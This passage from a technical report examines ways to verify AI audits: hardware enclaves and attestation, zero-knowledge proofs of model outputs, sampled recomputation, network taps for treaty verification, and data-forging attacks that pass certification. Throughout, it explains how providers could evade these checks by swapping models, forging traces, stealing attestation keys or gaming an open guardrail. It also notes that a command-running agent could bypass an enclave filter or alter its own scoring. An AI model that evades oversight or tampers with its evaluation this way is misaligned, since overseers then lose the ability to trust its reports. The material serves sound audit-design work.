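The protocol only partly resolves the preparing stage's question because it lets a provider audit the small model and serve the full one. Schnabl and colleagues treat the audit of the small model as a valid approximation. That is too generous for the insurer, because the signed link proves only that one model came from the other, not that both would pass the same test. In Zhang and Chu's employment audit, changing the number format moved the gap between men and women across the limit. The insurer's contract should therefore require the served model's digest to match the audited model's.

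Two details of the published pseudocode would also need fixing. First, the text describes an attestation that covers the result, but the pseudocode passes only the digests of the model and the test to the signing function. Anyone who implemented it literally would publish an unsigned score beside a genuine attestation. Second, the model and the test code share one sandbox, a software barrier inside the enclave. The sandbox protects the signing software from both but doesn't protect the scoring from the model. A model that can run commands could in principle change how the test code scores it, so an audit should keep the two apart.

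The serving stage protects only customers who check their attestations. An insurer could run the audited model in an enclave for the few who do and a cheaper model on ordinary servers for everyone else. The regulator could close this gap by requiring an attestation with every decision letter and checking a random sample.

### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues tested the protocol on Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of the technology, so they had to run the model without a GPU. They used Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, compressed to 4 bits per weight, and sent it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. For comparison, they ran the same compressed model on an ordinary processor with the same number of cores, and a 16-bit version on a GPU.

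| | Enclave | Ordinary processor | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on general knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The paper gives the cost as 21.7 times that of a GPU, but that figure is for the ordinary processor. The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. At these speeds, 100,000 tokens would take 15 hours in the enclave and about eight minutes on the GPU.

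The enclave caused little of the slowdown, since it ran only 10% slower than the ordinary processor. It cost twice as much mainly because it needed a larger rented machine. The enclave probably didn't lower accuracy either, because a difference of 1.2 percentage points on 500 questions is well within sampling error. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the larger difference from the GPU to the 4-bit format and a different input length limit. Some of the enclave's answers were also marked wrong because the scoring software could not parse them, and without those its accuracy was 57.4%. The insurer's contract needs a rule for scoring such answers, because here counting or excluding them changes the score by six points.

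### Confidential GPUs in 2026

Enclaves that include a GPU have removed most of this slowdown. Chantasantitam and colleagues ran the same model on the same general-knowledge benchmark, using an NVIDIA H100 GPU in confidential mode. All 57 subjects took 7.9 minutes, including about 12 seconds for hashing and attestation. The 2025 prototype would have needed days for the same test, though the two set-ups differ in too many ways for an exact comparison.

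Confidential mode still slows a GPU somewhat. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, measured two models on a rented H100. Confidential mode reduced total output by about 15% for the smaller model and 17% for the larger one (the paper reports these as 17.7% and 21.1% higher output with the mode off). The first word of an answer also took 21.8% and 27.8% longer to arrive. Wang and colleagues had switched off Secure Boot, a check on the software that loads at start-up, so they do not claim that the configuration was fully secure.

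The newer B200 loses less speed. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports a loss of 1% to 3% when the software is well configured. A model with 229 billion parameters ran about 1.5% slower on four GPUs and about 3% slower on eight. A year earlier, Schnabl and colleagues had listed the lack of multi-GPU support as a limit on model size.

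The same hardware can lose 30% to 40% of its performance with standard software. Confidential mode encrypts every command to the GPU, which raised the time per command from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds. A language model that sends nearly 200 commands for each step of its answer incurs this delay on every command. In a synthetic test, confidential mode took 2.41 times as long as normal mode when commands were sent one by one, but only 1.04 times as long when they were bundled into one submission. Confidential mode also encrypts traffic between GPUs, which is why training on eight GPUs still lost 10% to 13%.

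Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company with an interest in low figures, and they did not measure start-up or attestation time. But whichever study is right, the enclave would add little to the cost of an audit. Rescoring the insurer's 40,000 cases would cost about $16 on an ordinary GPU, and even the H100 penalty would add only about $3. The difference between 2% and 20% matters much more to a company that serves millions of users from enclaves all day.

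### Attesting properties other than a test score

An enclave can sign any property that a program can compute. Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *Laminator*, used this to make the entries in a model card verifiable. Their fairness attestation is a signature over the model's digest, the test set's digest and the gap

|P(refused | group 0) − P(refused | group 1)|,

which is the insurer's gap, since refusal rates differ between two groups by exactly as much as approval rates do. Other attestations cover accuracy, the make-up of the training data, the training run and single answers.

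Attestations are more useful when chained together. Suppose a statistics agency certifies that the test set with digest T represents the state's household-damage cases. One enclave attests that the model with digest M has a gap of 0.03 on T, and another attests that M refused a particular customer's case. The shared digests let that customer conclude that the refusal came from a model with a gap of 0.03 on a certified test set. The customer must still trust the agency's certification. The verifier also needs a list of which enclave programs may attest to which properties. Otherwise, the insurer could write a program that signs any gap it chooses.

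Attestation added at most 0.35% to the time of an accuracy test, but attesting single predictions from small models was expensive. The smallest model needed 0.75 milliseconds for a prediction and the attestation about 29 more. Duddu and colleagues suggest attesting once to a signing key that the enclave holds, and then signing each answer with that key. This cuts the overhead for the smallest model from 3,955% to 117%. (The paper's table gives 1.17%, but its own timings show that this is a ratio and not a percentage.)

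Laminator ran on ordinary processors, and its largest model had under 15 million parameters. PAL\*M, by some of the same researchers, extends the idea to language models with billions of parameters and to datasets that don't fit into an enclave's memory. Such datasets stay on an ordinary disk that the provider controls, so it could present one version of a record for hashing and another for the test. PAL\*M prevents this by hashing each record at the moment of use. Because training software reads records in random order, it multiplies the hashes together instead of chaining them:

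dataset digest = h(r₁ ‖ 1) × h(r₂ ‖ 2) × … × h(rₙ ‖ n) modulo a large prime.

The product of the hashes is the same in any order, but each hash includes the record's number, so a swap can be detected. Hashing took about 2.3 milliseconds per record in a test, so the insurer's 40,000 cases would take about a minute and a half. The total overhead on the general-knowledge benchmark was 8% to 11% with records on disk, compared with 2.5% or less when the dataset fitted into the enclave's memory.

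PAL\*M's attestation for an answer covers the weights, the tokenizer, the input and the output. It has no entry for a safety filter or routing rules. The insurer would have to build those into the enclave's software image so that the launch digest covers them.

### Gateways that can prove where a request went

A gateway decides which provider answers a request and writes the log used to explain the bill. In *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference*, Wang and Tian (2026) move the routing software into an enclave and let the customer set its limits. Each request carries a contract that specifies the permitted providers, models and web addresses, which to try first, which failures justify a switch, the maximum number of attempts, and the prices.

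Suppose a customer wants provider A and accepts provider B only if A times out. A response from B without an attempt at A would violate the contract, even though B is on the list. When the response is complete, the enclave signs a record of the attempts, the provider's reported usage, the charge and a digest of the full text. The customer's software recomputes the charge and the digest and rejects any mismatch.

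The software delayed 95% of requests by less than half a millisecond. However, the live trial included only 30 requests, each with one permitted route. Wang and Tian tested switching between providers separately.

This would catch a gateway that receives a request for GPT-5 and sends it to a small open model, but it wouldn't catch a substitution by the developer. The signed record shows that the request reached the right company's server with the right model name, and Wang and Tian state that one can't infer from this which model the company ran. To detect that, attestation would have to continue inside the developer's own service.

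### Proving that a filter ran

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) applies attestation to safety filters, or guardrails. A developer says that a specific open-source guardrail checks every response from an AI agent. Users can't tell whether it does, and the developer doesn't want to publish the agent. So the developer puts the guardrail into a wrapper program and starts the wrapper in an enclave, where the launch digest covers it. The private agent loads afterwards, and everything it sends or receives goes through the wrapper. Each response comes with an attestation that includes a digest of the prompt and the response.

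Jin and colleagues built this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and tested it by tampering. They altered the guardrail's code ten times, the attestation 100 times and the response 100 times, and verification correctly failed every time. Responses took 25% to 38% longer in the enclave, but these figures are rough because response times varied so much between requests. Rent rose from about 1 cent to 19 cents an hour because the enclave has to keep all its software in memory.

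A valid proof shows that the guardrail ran, but not that the response is safe. Jin and colleagues used Meta's Llama Guard 3 as the guardrail. On a set of user messages that included toxic ones, it missed 46% of the unsafe content, and 41% of what it flagged was safe. Since the guardrail is open source, a dishonest developer can also test harmful responses on a private copy until some get through, then serve those with a valid proof. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that misleads its users in this way, and they warn developers not to advertise the method as proof of safety.

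The prototype ran its wrapper program in the enclave but called Llama Guard through OpenRouter, a commercial gateway. The attestation therefore proves that the wrapper sent the text to OpenRouter and acted on the reply, but a user still has to trust OpenRouter to have run Llama Guard. An insurer that wants to prove its filter works should load the filter's weights into the enclave and include their digest in the attestation. The regulator would then have to measure how often that exact filter fails.

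### What the auditor still has to trust

Attestation replaces trust in the provider with trust in the chip maker, the attested code and the physical security of the machine.

Whoever controls the root signing key can certify a test that never ran. Intel controls the key for its own technology, and Amazon, which also owns the data centre, controls the one for Nitro Enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on several vendors' hardware, so that each reader can choose which signature to believe. This makes the result harder to fake, but it also increases the risk of theft, because a flaw in any one of the enclaves would leak the weights and the test cases.

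The launch digest will match even if the attested code has bugs. In the guardrail system, an agent that found a way to run commands inside the enclave could bypass the filter without changing the digest. Jin and colleagues address this by letting developers load only text prompts, which can't execute. Chantasantitam and colleagues checked PAL\*M's message protocol with a formal verification tool, which is good evidence about the protocol but assumes that the hardware works as described. They exclude physical attacks, such as tampering with the wiring to the memory.

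Those attacks turned out to be cheap. In 2025 researchers from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham presented Battering RAM, a device that sits between a server's processor and its memory. KU Leuven says it costs less than 50 euros. It redirects protected memory addresses so that an attacker can corrupt encrypted data or replay old data. The Hacker News (2025) reports that it defeats Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP enclaves on servers with DDR4 memory. Intel acknowledges that attackers can use this device and a similar one, WireTap, to attack the keys that sign SGX attestations, but says such attacks are outside the scope of what its memory encryption protects.

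In October 2025, a team that included researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue published TEE.fail, an attack that also works on newer servers, which use DDR5 memory, and cost them under $1,000. They extracted attestation keys from Intel machines that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date. With those keys, they ran GPU work outside any enclave and still passed NVIDIA's attestation. AMD says in a security notice, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), that it plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope. Intel kept its earlier position in a similar notice, *TEE.fail* (2025).

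For the regulator, a stolen attestation key is worse than a data leak, because the insurer could use the key to sign a reported gap of 0.03 for a test that never took place. The signature, certificate chain, challenge and launch digest would all pass the regulator's checks.

*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces the Battering RAM and TEE.fail attacks to a shared weakness: the same data at the same memory address always encrypts to the same result. Fixing this requires changing the processor, so servers already in use will keep the weakness. The paper also points out that an attacker has to install the attack device by hand, which is difficult in a well-guarded data centre.

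How much protection this offers depends on who controls physical access to the machine. If the insurer rents its machines from a cloud company, its staff can't get near them, and the attack would need an accomplice at the cloud company. A developer that runs its models in its own data centre has all the access it needs. Vendors designed enclaves mainly to protect a customer's data from the machine's owner, but they exclude physical tampering by the owner from the threats they defend against. In an audit of a large AI developer, that owner may be the party under suspicion. A contract that relies on attestation should therefore specify where the machine is and who can open it.

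Guarded buildings don't help against attacks that need no physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors that extracts the secret from which a processor derives its attestation keys. The contract should therefore also name acceptable processor generations, and lapse when somebody breaks one of them. An auditor who can't accept any of these dependencies needs evidence that doesn't rely on trusted hardware, such as a zero-knowledge proof, which takes far more computation to produce.

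## Proving or recomputing the result without trusted hardware

A zero-knowledge proof means the regulator doesn't have to trust a chip maker, and it also prevents the cheating that was easy in audits by query. In the earlier example, an insurer that knew the audit cases could hide an unfair gap by changing 14 of 400 decisions. If every decision needs a proof, the insurer can't change any of them, because each has to follow from the weights it committed to before it saw the cases.

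### Turning a network into equations

Most proof systems work with *constraints*, which are equations between whole numbers that all hold only if every step of a calculation is right. Take a single artificial neuron with inputs 0.80 and 0.50 and weights 0.52 and −0.31. It multiplies each input by its weight, adds the results, and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. Multiplying the inputs and weights by 100 turns them into whole numbers, and the calculation becomes five constraints:

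1. 52 × 80 = 4,160.
2. −31 × 50 = −1,550.
3. 4,160 − 1,550 = 2,610.
4. 2,610 = 100 × 26 + 10, with a remainder between 0 and 99. This step returns the total to the original scale.
5. The pair (26, 26) appears in a public table that gives the correct output for every possible total.

The neuron's output is 26, which stands for 0.26. The exact answer is 0.261, and such rounding errors cause trouble later on.

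The prover (here the insurer) commits to the weights and to all the intermediate numbers. The verifier must then satisfy herself that millions or billions of constraints hold, without seeing the numbers or redoing the work. Let e₁, e₂ and so on be the errors in the constraints, each zero if its constraint holds. The verifier checks one equation,

λ₁e₁ + λ₂e₂ + λ₃e₃ + … = 0,

where the λs are random numbers that the prover learns only after committing. If even one error is not zero, the sum comes to zero only by a coincidence too unlikely to matter. In practice the two sides don't need a live exchange. The prover computes the λs by hashing its own commitments, so it cannot choose convenient ones.

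Randomness also reduces the work of checking matrix multiplications, which make up most of a language model's arithmetic. To check that C = A × B for matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, a verifier can pick a random vector r and compare C × r with A × (B × r). That takes about 50 million multiplications instead of 69 billion. Proof systems for neural networks use related checks on committed matrices that the verifier never sees.

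### From proved answers to a proved score

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, gave the first end-to-end demonstration that this can certify test results for many kinds of model. A zkSNARK is a type of zero-knowledge proof that is short and needs no back-and-forth. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Software converts the model into constraints and produces two keys, a large one for making proofs and a small one for checking them.
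2. The provider runs the model on the test set in the usual way and saves the inputs and outputs.
3. For each test case, it produces a proof that a model whose weights have the digest H(W) gives this output for this input.
4. It combines the proofs into a single claim about the score.

The simplest way to combine the proofs is to put them all in one file. The regulator checks each proof, confirms that they all have the same digest, and computes the accuracy and the approval gap herself. She can also compute anything else the answers reveal, such as a gap between age groups that nobody asked about. Providers may dislike this, and a competitor could use the published answers to train a copycat model.

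The alternative is a further proof that all the individual proofs are valid and that together they give a score of 96%. This proof reveals only the score, but it takes more computation, and somebody has to check the code that computes the score. The plain file seems better for a regulator who can keep the answers confidential.

The same keys work after the audit. A customer who doubts a decision can demand a proof that the audited model gives that answer for that input. The insurer can produce the proof later, so proving doesn't delay the original answer. South and colleagues acknowledge that a proof made later is slightly weaker evidence. It shows the insurer has a model that gives this answer, but a cheaper model could have produced the same answer originally.

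Some trust is still needed because the proof system relies on public parameters, and anyone who knew the random secrets used to create them could forge proofs. Many contributors therefore create the parameters together, each adding a secret and then destroying it. The parameters are safe if at least one contributor really destroyed their secret.

### What a proof costs

In 2024, generating proofs was impractical for all but tiny models. The largest language model that South and colleagues tried had 250,000 parameters. Proving a single output token took 46 minutes and required a 219 GB proving key, while checking the 0.7 MB proof took under three seconds. This imbalance is typical and suits an audit, since the party making the claim does most of the computation.

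Systems designed for language models are far more efficient. zkLLM, also from 2024, handles models with up to 13 billion parameters. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) ran it on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with a consumer graphics card. One proof took 388 seconds to make and 2.4 seconds to check. zkLLM's developers report a proof size of 183 kB.

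*VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent figures for reward models, which score other models' answers during training. For models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and texts of 128 to 1,024 tokens, producing the complete evidence for one score took 50 to 206 seconds, and checking it took 2 to 5 seconds.

A reward model gives one number per text, much as the insurer's model gives one decision per case, so these times allow a rough estimate for the audit. Proving all 40,000 decisions would take between 550 and 2,300 hours of computing. If each proof occupies one graphics processor at the rental price that Zhang and Chu used, the proofs would cost roughly $2,000 to $8,000, against about $16 for running the model. A larger model would cost more, but this is a modest price for a regulatory audit, and the insurer could spread the work over many machines. Proving every decision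 the insurer makes afterwards would be much harder to justify, since a decision that takes under half a second to compute would take minutes to prove.

Proving that the arithmetic is correct is also not enough to verify a claim about a deployed model. Liao and colleagues took an ordinary proof of a model's calculation and altered the accompanying details, such as which request or model version it belonged to, in six kinds of ways. The proof remained valid each time because the details were only labels attached to it. In their own system, the auditor's check covers the request, the weights, the numerical settings and the checking software, and it rejected every such alteration they tried.

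The proof starts from the numbers that represent the text inside the model, so it doesn't cover the step that turns the text into those numbers. Unless something else checks this step, a dishonest provider could presumably prove the correct score for a different text.

### The proved model and the served model

Proof systems compute with whole numbers, which in effect gives them a fixed number of decimal places. Deployed models use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits and are rounded at every step. A proof therefore usually covers a slightly different model from the one customers use. When Liao and colleagues compared the two versions of their reward models on pairs of answers, both versions scored the same answer higher in 93.5% to 99% of pairs, depending on the setting.

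Whether that is good enough depends on how close the claim is to its limit. Suppose the insurer proves an accuracy of 96% and a gap of 0.03 for the fixed-point version, and the served version makes a different decision in a share d of cases in each group. The served version's accuracy could be up to d lower. Its gap could be up to 2d larger, because the two groups' approval rates could move in opposite directions. Guaranteeing an accuracy of at least 95% and a gap of at most 0.05 therefore requires d to be no more than 1%. The best agreement in the reward-model experiments would only just meet this requirement, though the two versions might agree more often on the insurer's simpler yes-or-no decisions.

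The regulator also can't rely on the insurer to report d truthfully. She could estimate it by taking a random sample of decision letters that customers already have and asking for proofs of those cases. Alternatively, the insurer could serve the fixed-point version, which would remove the discrepancy but require giving up the floating-point software and formats that companies normally use for speed.

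A proof could in principle reproduce every floating-point rounding step. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists this as an open problem. Reproducing the rounding would add to the already large amount of computation a proof requires, and nobody seems to know by how much.

### Checking a few paths through the network

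Anchuri and colleagues propose a much cheaper check that gives up certainty. It relies on the *trace*, the list of values that all the neurons produce while the model computes an answer. If a provider runs a different model, many of those values will not fit the real model's weights. The check works like this:

1. The provider publishes the root of a Merkle tree over the model's weights.
2. For each query, it sends the answer along with the root of a second tree, built over the trace.
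3. The verifier replies with a random number, which selects one output neuron and a chain of neurons leading back from it to the input, one per layer.
4. For each neuron on this path, the provider reveals its value, the values of all the neurons that feed into it, and the weights on those connections, with Merkle proofs that they are the committed ones.
5. The verifier recomputes each neuron on the path and rejects the answer if any value is wrong.

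Checking a path works better than checking scattered single neurons because the early layers of similar models behave almost identically, so a random neuron there would probably pass the check even in a substituted model. Every path also ends at the input, which the verifier knows.

The time saved is very large. The measurements below are for the same Llama 2 model on the same machine, except for zkLLM's proof size, which comes from its developers.

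| | Full proof (zkLLM) | One sampled path |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's extra time | 388 seconds | About 6 milliseconds |
| Data sent to the verifier | 183 kB | About 3.4 MB |
| Time to check | 2.4 seconds | 12 milliseconds |

The protocol is not zero-knowledge, because each path reveals some of the model's weights and internal values. An insurer that wants to keep its model secret would reveal a little more of it with every check.

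The experiments suggest that a simple model swap would be clearly detectable. Anchuri and colleagues compared Llama 2 with its chat version, whose weights differ only slightly, and found measurable differences in every block of layers, growing towards the output. They also tried to forge traces, but in the main attack on the language model, none of about 3.5 million paths came close to matching the real trace.

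These results are less conclusive than they look, because the experiments measured how far the suspect values were from the true ones, which the verifier never sees. The verifier checks only whether each value follows from the values before it, so a forged trace could be far from the true one and still pass most of these checks.

The paper acknowledges that a provider could deliberately forge a result by altering a single neuron and computing everything else honestly. In a layer of N neurons, checking a random path would detect this with probability at most 1/N. Llama 2's main layers are 4,096 neurons wide, so a 95% chance of detection would take about 12,300 paths. At 3.4 MB each, they would total about 42 GB, roughly three times the size of the model. Security against arbitrary cheating remains an open problem for language models. The method is better suited to catching a provider that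 runs a cheaper model without trying to forge anything.

Anchuri and colleagues also describe a protocol in which two servers run the same model and at least one of them is honest. If their answers differ, a referee repeatedly halves the calculation to find the first step at which they disagree, then recomputes only that step. For a million steps, the search takes about 20 rounds. But the insurer would have to give its secret model to a second company.

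### Recomputing a random sample

The most direct check is to run the model again. An auditor who has access to the weights can recompute a small random share of past requests and compare the answers. If she recomputes a share π of all requests and a substitute model answered k of them, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − π)^k.

With π at 0.1% and k at 5,000, the chance of catching the substitution is 1 − 0.999^5000, or about 99.3%, regardless of the total number of requests. If the substitute answered only 500 requests, the chance would drop to 39%, so this method works well for routine substitution but would often miss a rare one.

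The 99.3% figure also depends on two conditions. First, the provider must be unable to predict the sample. It must commit to its answers before the auditor draws the requests, or it could use the real model on only those requests. Second, mismatches must be reliable evidence of cheating. Suppose the service handles 10 million requests and one honest answer in a thousand fails to match when recomputed. The auditor would then see about ten mismatches from honest answers and five from dishonest ones, and couldn't tell them apart.

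Yes-or-no decisions cause the opposite problem, because a substitute that is cheaper to run might make the same decision as the insurer's real model in 95% of cases. Recomputing a decision would then reveal the substitution only in the other 5%, and the chance of catching any of the 5,000 substitutions would fall from 99.3% to about 22%.

Recording the model's intermediate values, not just its decision, would catch a substitute that reaches the right decision by a different calculation. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AFTUNE, a system for checking both fine-tuning (further training on a customer's data) and ordinary use. It divides the model into blocks of consecutive layers. Each time the model runs, the provider saves the values that pass from one block to the next and sends the customer their digests. The customer later picks blocks at random,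 and for each one the checker loads the saved input, recomputes the output and compares it with the saved output.

AFTUNE recomputes the blocks inside a processor enclave because the customer isn't allowed to see the weights. It therefore still relies on trusted hardware, but only for the spot checks. The model itself can run on ordinary graphics processors. A regulator who held a copy of the model in escrow could recompute the blocks on her own machine, without an enclave.

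Jin and colleagues measured the overhead during fine-tuning. Training took 11% to 28% longer for a 14-billion-parameter model and 18% to 36% longer for an 8-billion-parameter model, and larger blocks added less time. The saved data took up 131 to 304 GB for 2,048 training examples. Rechecking one block in the enclave took between 21 seconds and two minutes.

Sampling blocks often misses cheating that affects only a few of them. If the provider skips half of the training steps, checking 5% of the blocks catches it 99.3% of the time. If it tampers with a single block, the chance of detection is the share of blocks that the customer checks. A provider could also exploit this when answering requests, for example by replacing one of a model's eight blocks with a cheaper version. An auditor who checks one random block in each sampled request would notice only an eighth of the time, which lowers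 the 99.3% to about 46%.

Even slow proofs can be useful for sampling, because the auditor's confidence depends more on the number of checks than on the size of the service. If n randomly chosen checks all pass, the auditor can be 95% confident that the share of bad requests is below roughly 3/n. Cankaya applies this to a company with 200,000 graphics processors. Setting aside 100 of them to run zkLLM on a model with 13 billion parameters would produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If a full day's proofs all passed, the auditor could be 95% confident that the company was cheating on no more than 0.028% of requests, although the proofs would cover only one request in 1.6 million.

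### Why honest recomputations don't match

Two computers can run the same model on the same input and get slightly different numbers because of rounding. In 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 equals 0, because the format has too few digits to hold the extra 1. If the subtraction comes first, (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 equals 1. A neural network adds up long lists of numbers, and a graphics processor splits each list into pieces whose size and order depend on the chip, the software and how many requests the processor handles at once.

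The numerical differences are usually tiny, but they can change a language model's next word when two candidates are almost tied, and everything after that word may change too. The auditor can avoid this by feeding the recorded answer back into the model and checking how well each word fits the model's predictions, instead of generating a new answer. She still needs a tolerance because the numerical differences remain.

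AFTUNE accepts a recomputed block if

‖recomputed − recorded‖ / ‖recorded‖ ≤ τ,

where ‖·‖ is the overall size of a list of numbers and τ is the tolerance. To choose τ, an auditor can run the honest model on different machines, see how large the error gets, and set the limit just above that. Larger blocks need a looser limit because errors build up from layer to layer.

Any tolerance gives a dishonest provider some freedom to alter the saved values. Small changes, each within the limit, could together push the final answer from "refuse" to "approve". Jin and colleagues tested how small such changes can be. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the changes needed were often no larger than honest rounding errors, so no limit could reliably separate the two. In 32-bit arithmetic, the honest errors were 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller, well below the changes needed for the smallest successful attack.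 Jin and colleagues therefore recommend 32-bit arithmetic as the minimum for checking a model's answers.

They add that a provider would rarely have time to work out these changes while a customer waits for a reply. That may protect a chatbot, but an insurer that takes days to decide a case has enough time, so it would need the much slower 32-bit format.

Exact replay would avoid tolerances. Cankaya argues that the rounding is predictable if the provider records the chip type, the exact weights, the software versions, how it divides the work among chips, and the number of requests in each batch. Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and it is a single number. An auditor could then reproduce every rounding step, even on a different kind of chip. Cankaya has demonstrated this for a model with 4 billion parameters, but the software is not yet optimised for speed. If exact replay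 works at scale, it looks like the better solution, since a contract could then treat any difference as a failure.

### Rivals who trust no common chip maker

Suppose the United States and China agreed to run only models that had passed certain safety tests. Neither would accept an attestation signed by the other's chips or let the other's inspectors read its models or its users' data. Cankaya designed a system for this situation, in which the country under inspection is the prover and the other is the verifier.

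1. *Capture.* Simple devices called network taps sit on the cables that carry requests and answers in and out of a group of AI servers. They hash everything that passes, and only the hashes leave the building. The prover keeps the original data.
2. *Check the taps.* A glass splitter copies each tap's output to the prover, who recomputes the hashes to make sure that the verifier's device isn't smuggling out secrets.
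3. *Challenge.* The verifier later picks some hashes at random. The prover must enter the matching data into an isolated computer room inside its own facility. If it can't, it fails.
4. *Recompute.* At least three separate computers rerun the sampled work. The prover trusts one, the verifier another and a third party the third. A result leaves the room only if they all agree.

The computers in the last step can use fast, untrusted chips. A small, simple device sends each chip the input but not the prover's claimed answer, so a sabotaged chip can't fake a match.

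Network taps also address a weakness in ordinary sampling. A provider that keeps its own records can leave out requests that a substitute model answered, so a sample drawn from those records will never include them. A tap hashes all traffic, including those requests.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper led by researchers at RAND, identify six largely independent layers of verification that states could combine:

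| Layer | Where the evidence comes from | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Records that the chips produce | States may not trust the supplier |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power use and similar measurements | Analysis probably needs separate trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff who report violations | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
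| Interviews | Inconsistencies between accounts | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Spying, hacking and intercepted signals | Third parties can't easily check it |

Enclaves belong to the first layer. Cankaya's design belongs to the second, though it normally taps the link to the outside world instead of the much heavier traffic between chips. Baker and colleagues judged that the layers based on chips, taps and sensors would probably remain vulnerable to evasion until research made substantial progress.

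Cankaya acknowledges that much of the draft's proposal is untested. It assumes that the data entering the servers can explain nearly all the data leaving them, but nobody has published what that traffic consists of. It needs a device, built from simple fixed circuits, that removes hidden signals from network traffic, and no one has made one. Guards and sensors have to stop the prover from bypassing the taps by radio or through the power lines. The three computers must not share a flaw, and the isolated room must leak almost nothing, because the verifier's own machine handles the prover's weights there. The two countries would also need a way to tell a technical fault from an attempt to cheat, which the draft leaves to negotiators.

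Even a perfect tap covers only the buildings where it is installed. A state could comply fully in its declared data centres and run forbidden models in a secret one. Intelligence agencies and whistleblowers would have to find the secret data centre. According to Baker and colleagues, the verification layers that depend on people also need the least preparation.

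## Why a certified score can fail after deployment

A valid proof can show that the insurer's committed model got 96% of the audit cases right, but the regulator also cares about how the model decides all the other cases. Luck and colleagues (USENIX Security 2026) show that a model can do well on the audit and terribly everywhere else, even if the provider runs the committed model, changes no answers and proves every result.

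### Training a model to pass

The attack works when the insurer sees the audit cases before it commits to a model. It can then build training data that give the correct answer for each audit case but follow a different rule, such as refusing, for everything else. A model trained on these data passes the audit because it has memorised the correct answers.

Some schemes also require the provider to prove that it trained its model correctly on data it committed to. That doesn't help here, because the insurer did train its model correctly, but on forged data that the scheme lets it keep secret. Luck and colleagues call this a *data-forging attack*.

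The experiments used six public datasets, on subjects such as credit, employment and criminal reoffending. The audit set usually had 1,000 cases, and a separate 30% of each dataset stood in for real use. Most of the models were decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions.

| What the auditor measures | On the audit set | On fresh cases |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, in one of the attacks | Over 99% | Under 30% |
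| Gap between men and women, three datasets | Close to 0 | Close to 1 |
| Share refused, employment data | Close to an honest model's | Close to 100% |
| Accuracy of a neural network, employment data | 88.8% | 69.8% |

The third row is the more realistic case, because an insurer saves money by refusing nearly everyone. That model was still right about 60% of the time on fresh cases, because about 60% of the people in the dataset belonged in the "refuse" group. The first row is the most dramatic, but an insurer has little use for a model that is wrong 70% of the time.

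The evidence that the attack works is weaker for neural networks. Luck and colleagues prove that it works on decision trees, and a variant also succeeded against XGBoost, a popular method that combines many trees. The neural network in the table would have failed the insurer's 95% threshold even on the cases it was trained to pass. A larger network might memorise those cases better, so a regulator shouldn't rely on this failure as protection.

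The paper also reports that the attacks on accuracy and fairness work when the provider knows only a small part of the audit set. This seems less worrying, because a provider that knows a tenth of the cases can raise a true accuracy of 90% only to about 91%. In the experiments, one setting controlled both how much of the audit set the provider exploited and how much of its other training data it falsified, so a provider that knew only a small part of the audit set also falsified little of its other data.

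### A privacy certificate and a statistical check

*Differential privacy* limits how much a trained model can reveal about any one person in its training data. With privacy parameter ε, adding or removing one record changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. A scheme called Confidential-DPproof lets a provider prove that it added enough random noise during training to meet this limit. Noise makes a model less accurate, so the provider may want to add less.

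The limit assumes that each person appears in the data once. If someone's record appears k times, the limit for that person loosens to e^(kε). With ε = 1 and ten copies, the permitted factor rises from 2.7 to about 22,000, and the proof remains valid. This attack needs no knowledge of audit cases because the scheme doesn't use them. Luck and colleagues support the attack with an argument rather than measurements.

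Luck and colleagues tested whether an auditor could detect forged data by comparing them with the cases in her audit set, which she could do through a further zero-knowledge proof without seeing the data. They tried two standard checks, Welch's t-test for differences in averages and Levene's test for differences in spread, and neither ever flagged the forged data. In one comparison of ages, the t-test's statistic was 0.65 for honest training data and 0.003 for forged data, where zero means identical averages. The forged data matched the audit set more closely than honest data did because the provider had built the forged data from that set.

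An auditor could treat such a close match as suspicious, but the provider could then make the match a little worse, at some risk of failing the audit. The paper proves that a broad family of checks based on summary statistics has the same weakness, but it doesn't prove this for every possible check.

### Which published schemes resist

Luck and colleagues examined nine published certification schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. Three are vulnerable as designed: Confidential-DPproof; a fairness scheme that assumes the provider commits to its training data honestly; and another that lets the provider supply the audit data. (Papernot, one of Luck's co-authors, also co-wrote the papers on the first two.) The other three are accuracy schemes whose papers don't specify when the provider sees the test cases. They become vulnerable if the auditor uses a public dataset, which all three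 papers suggest as an option.

The schemes that resisted did so for different reasons:

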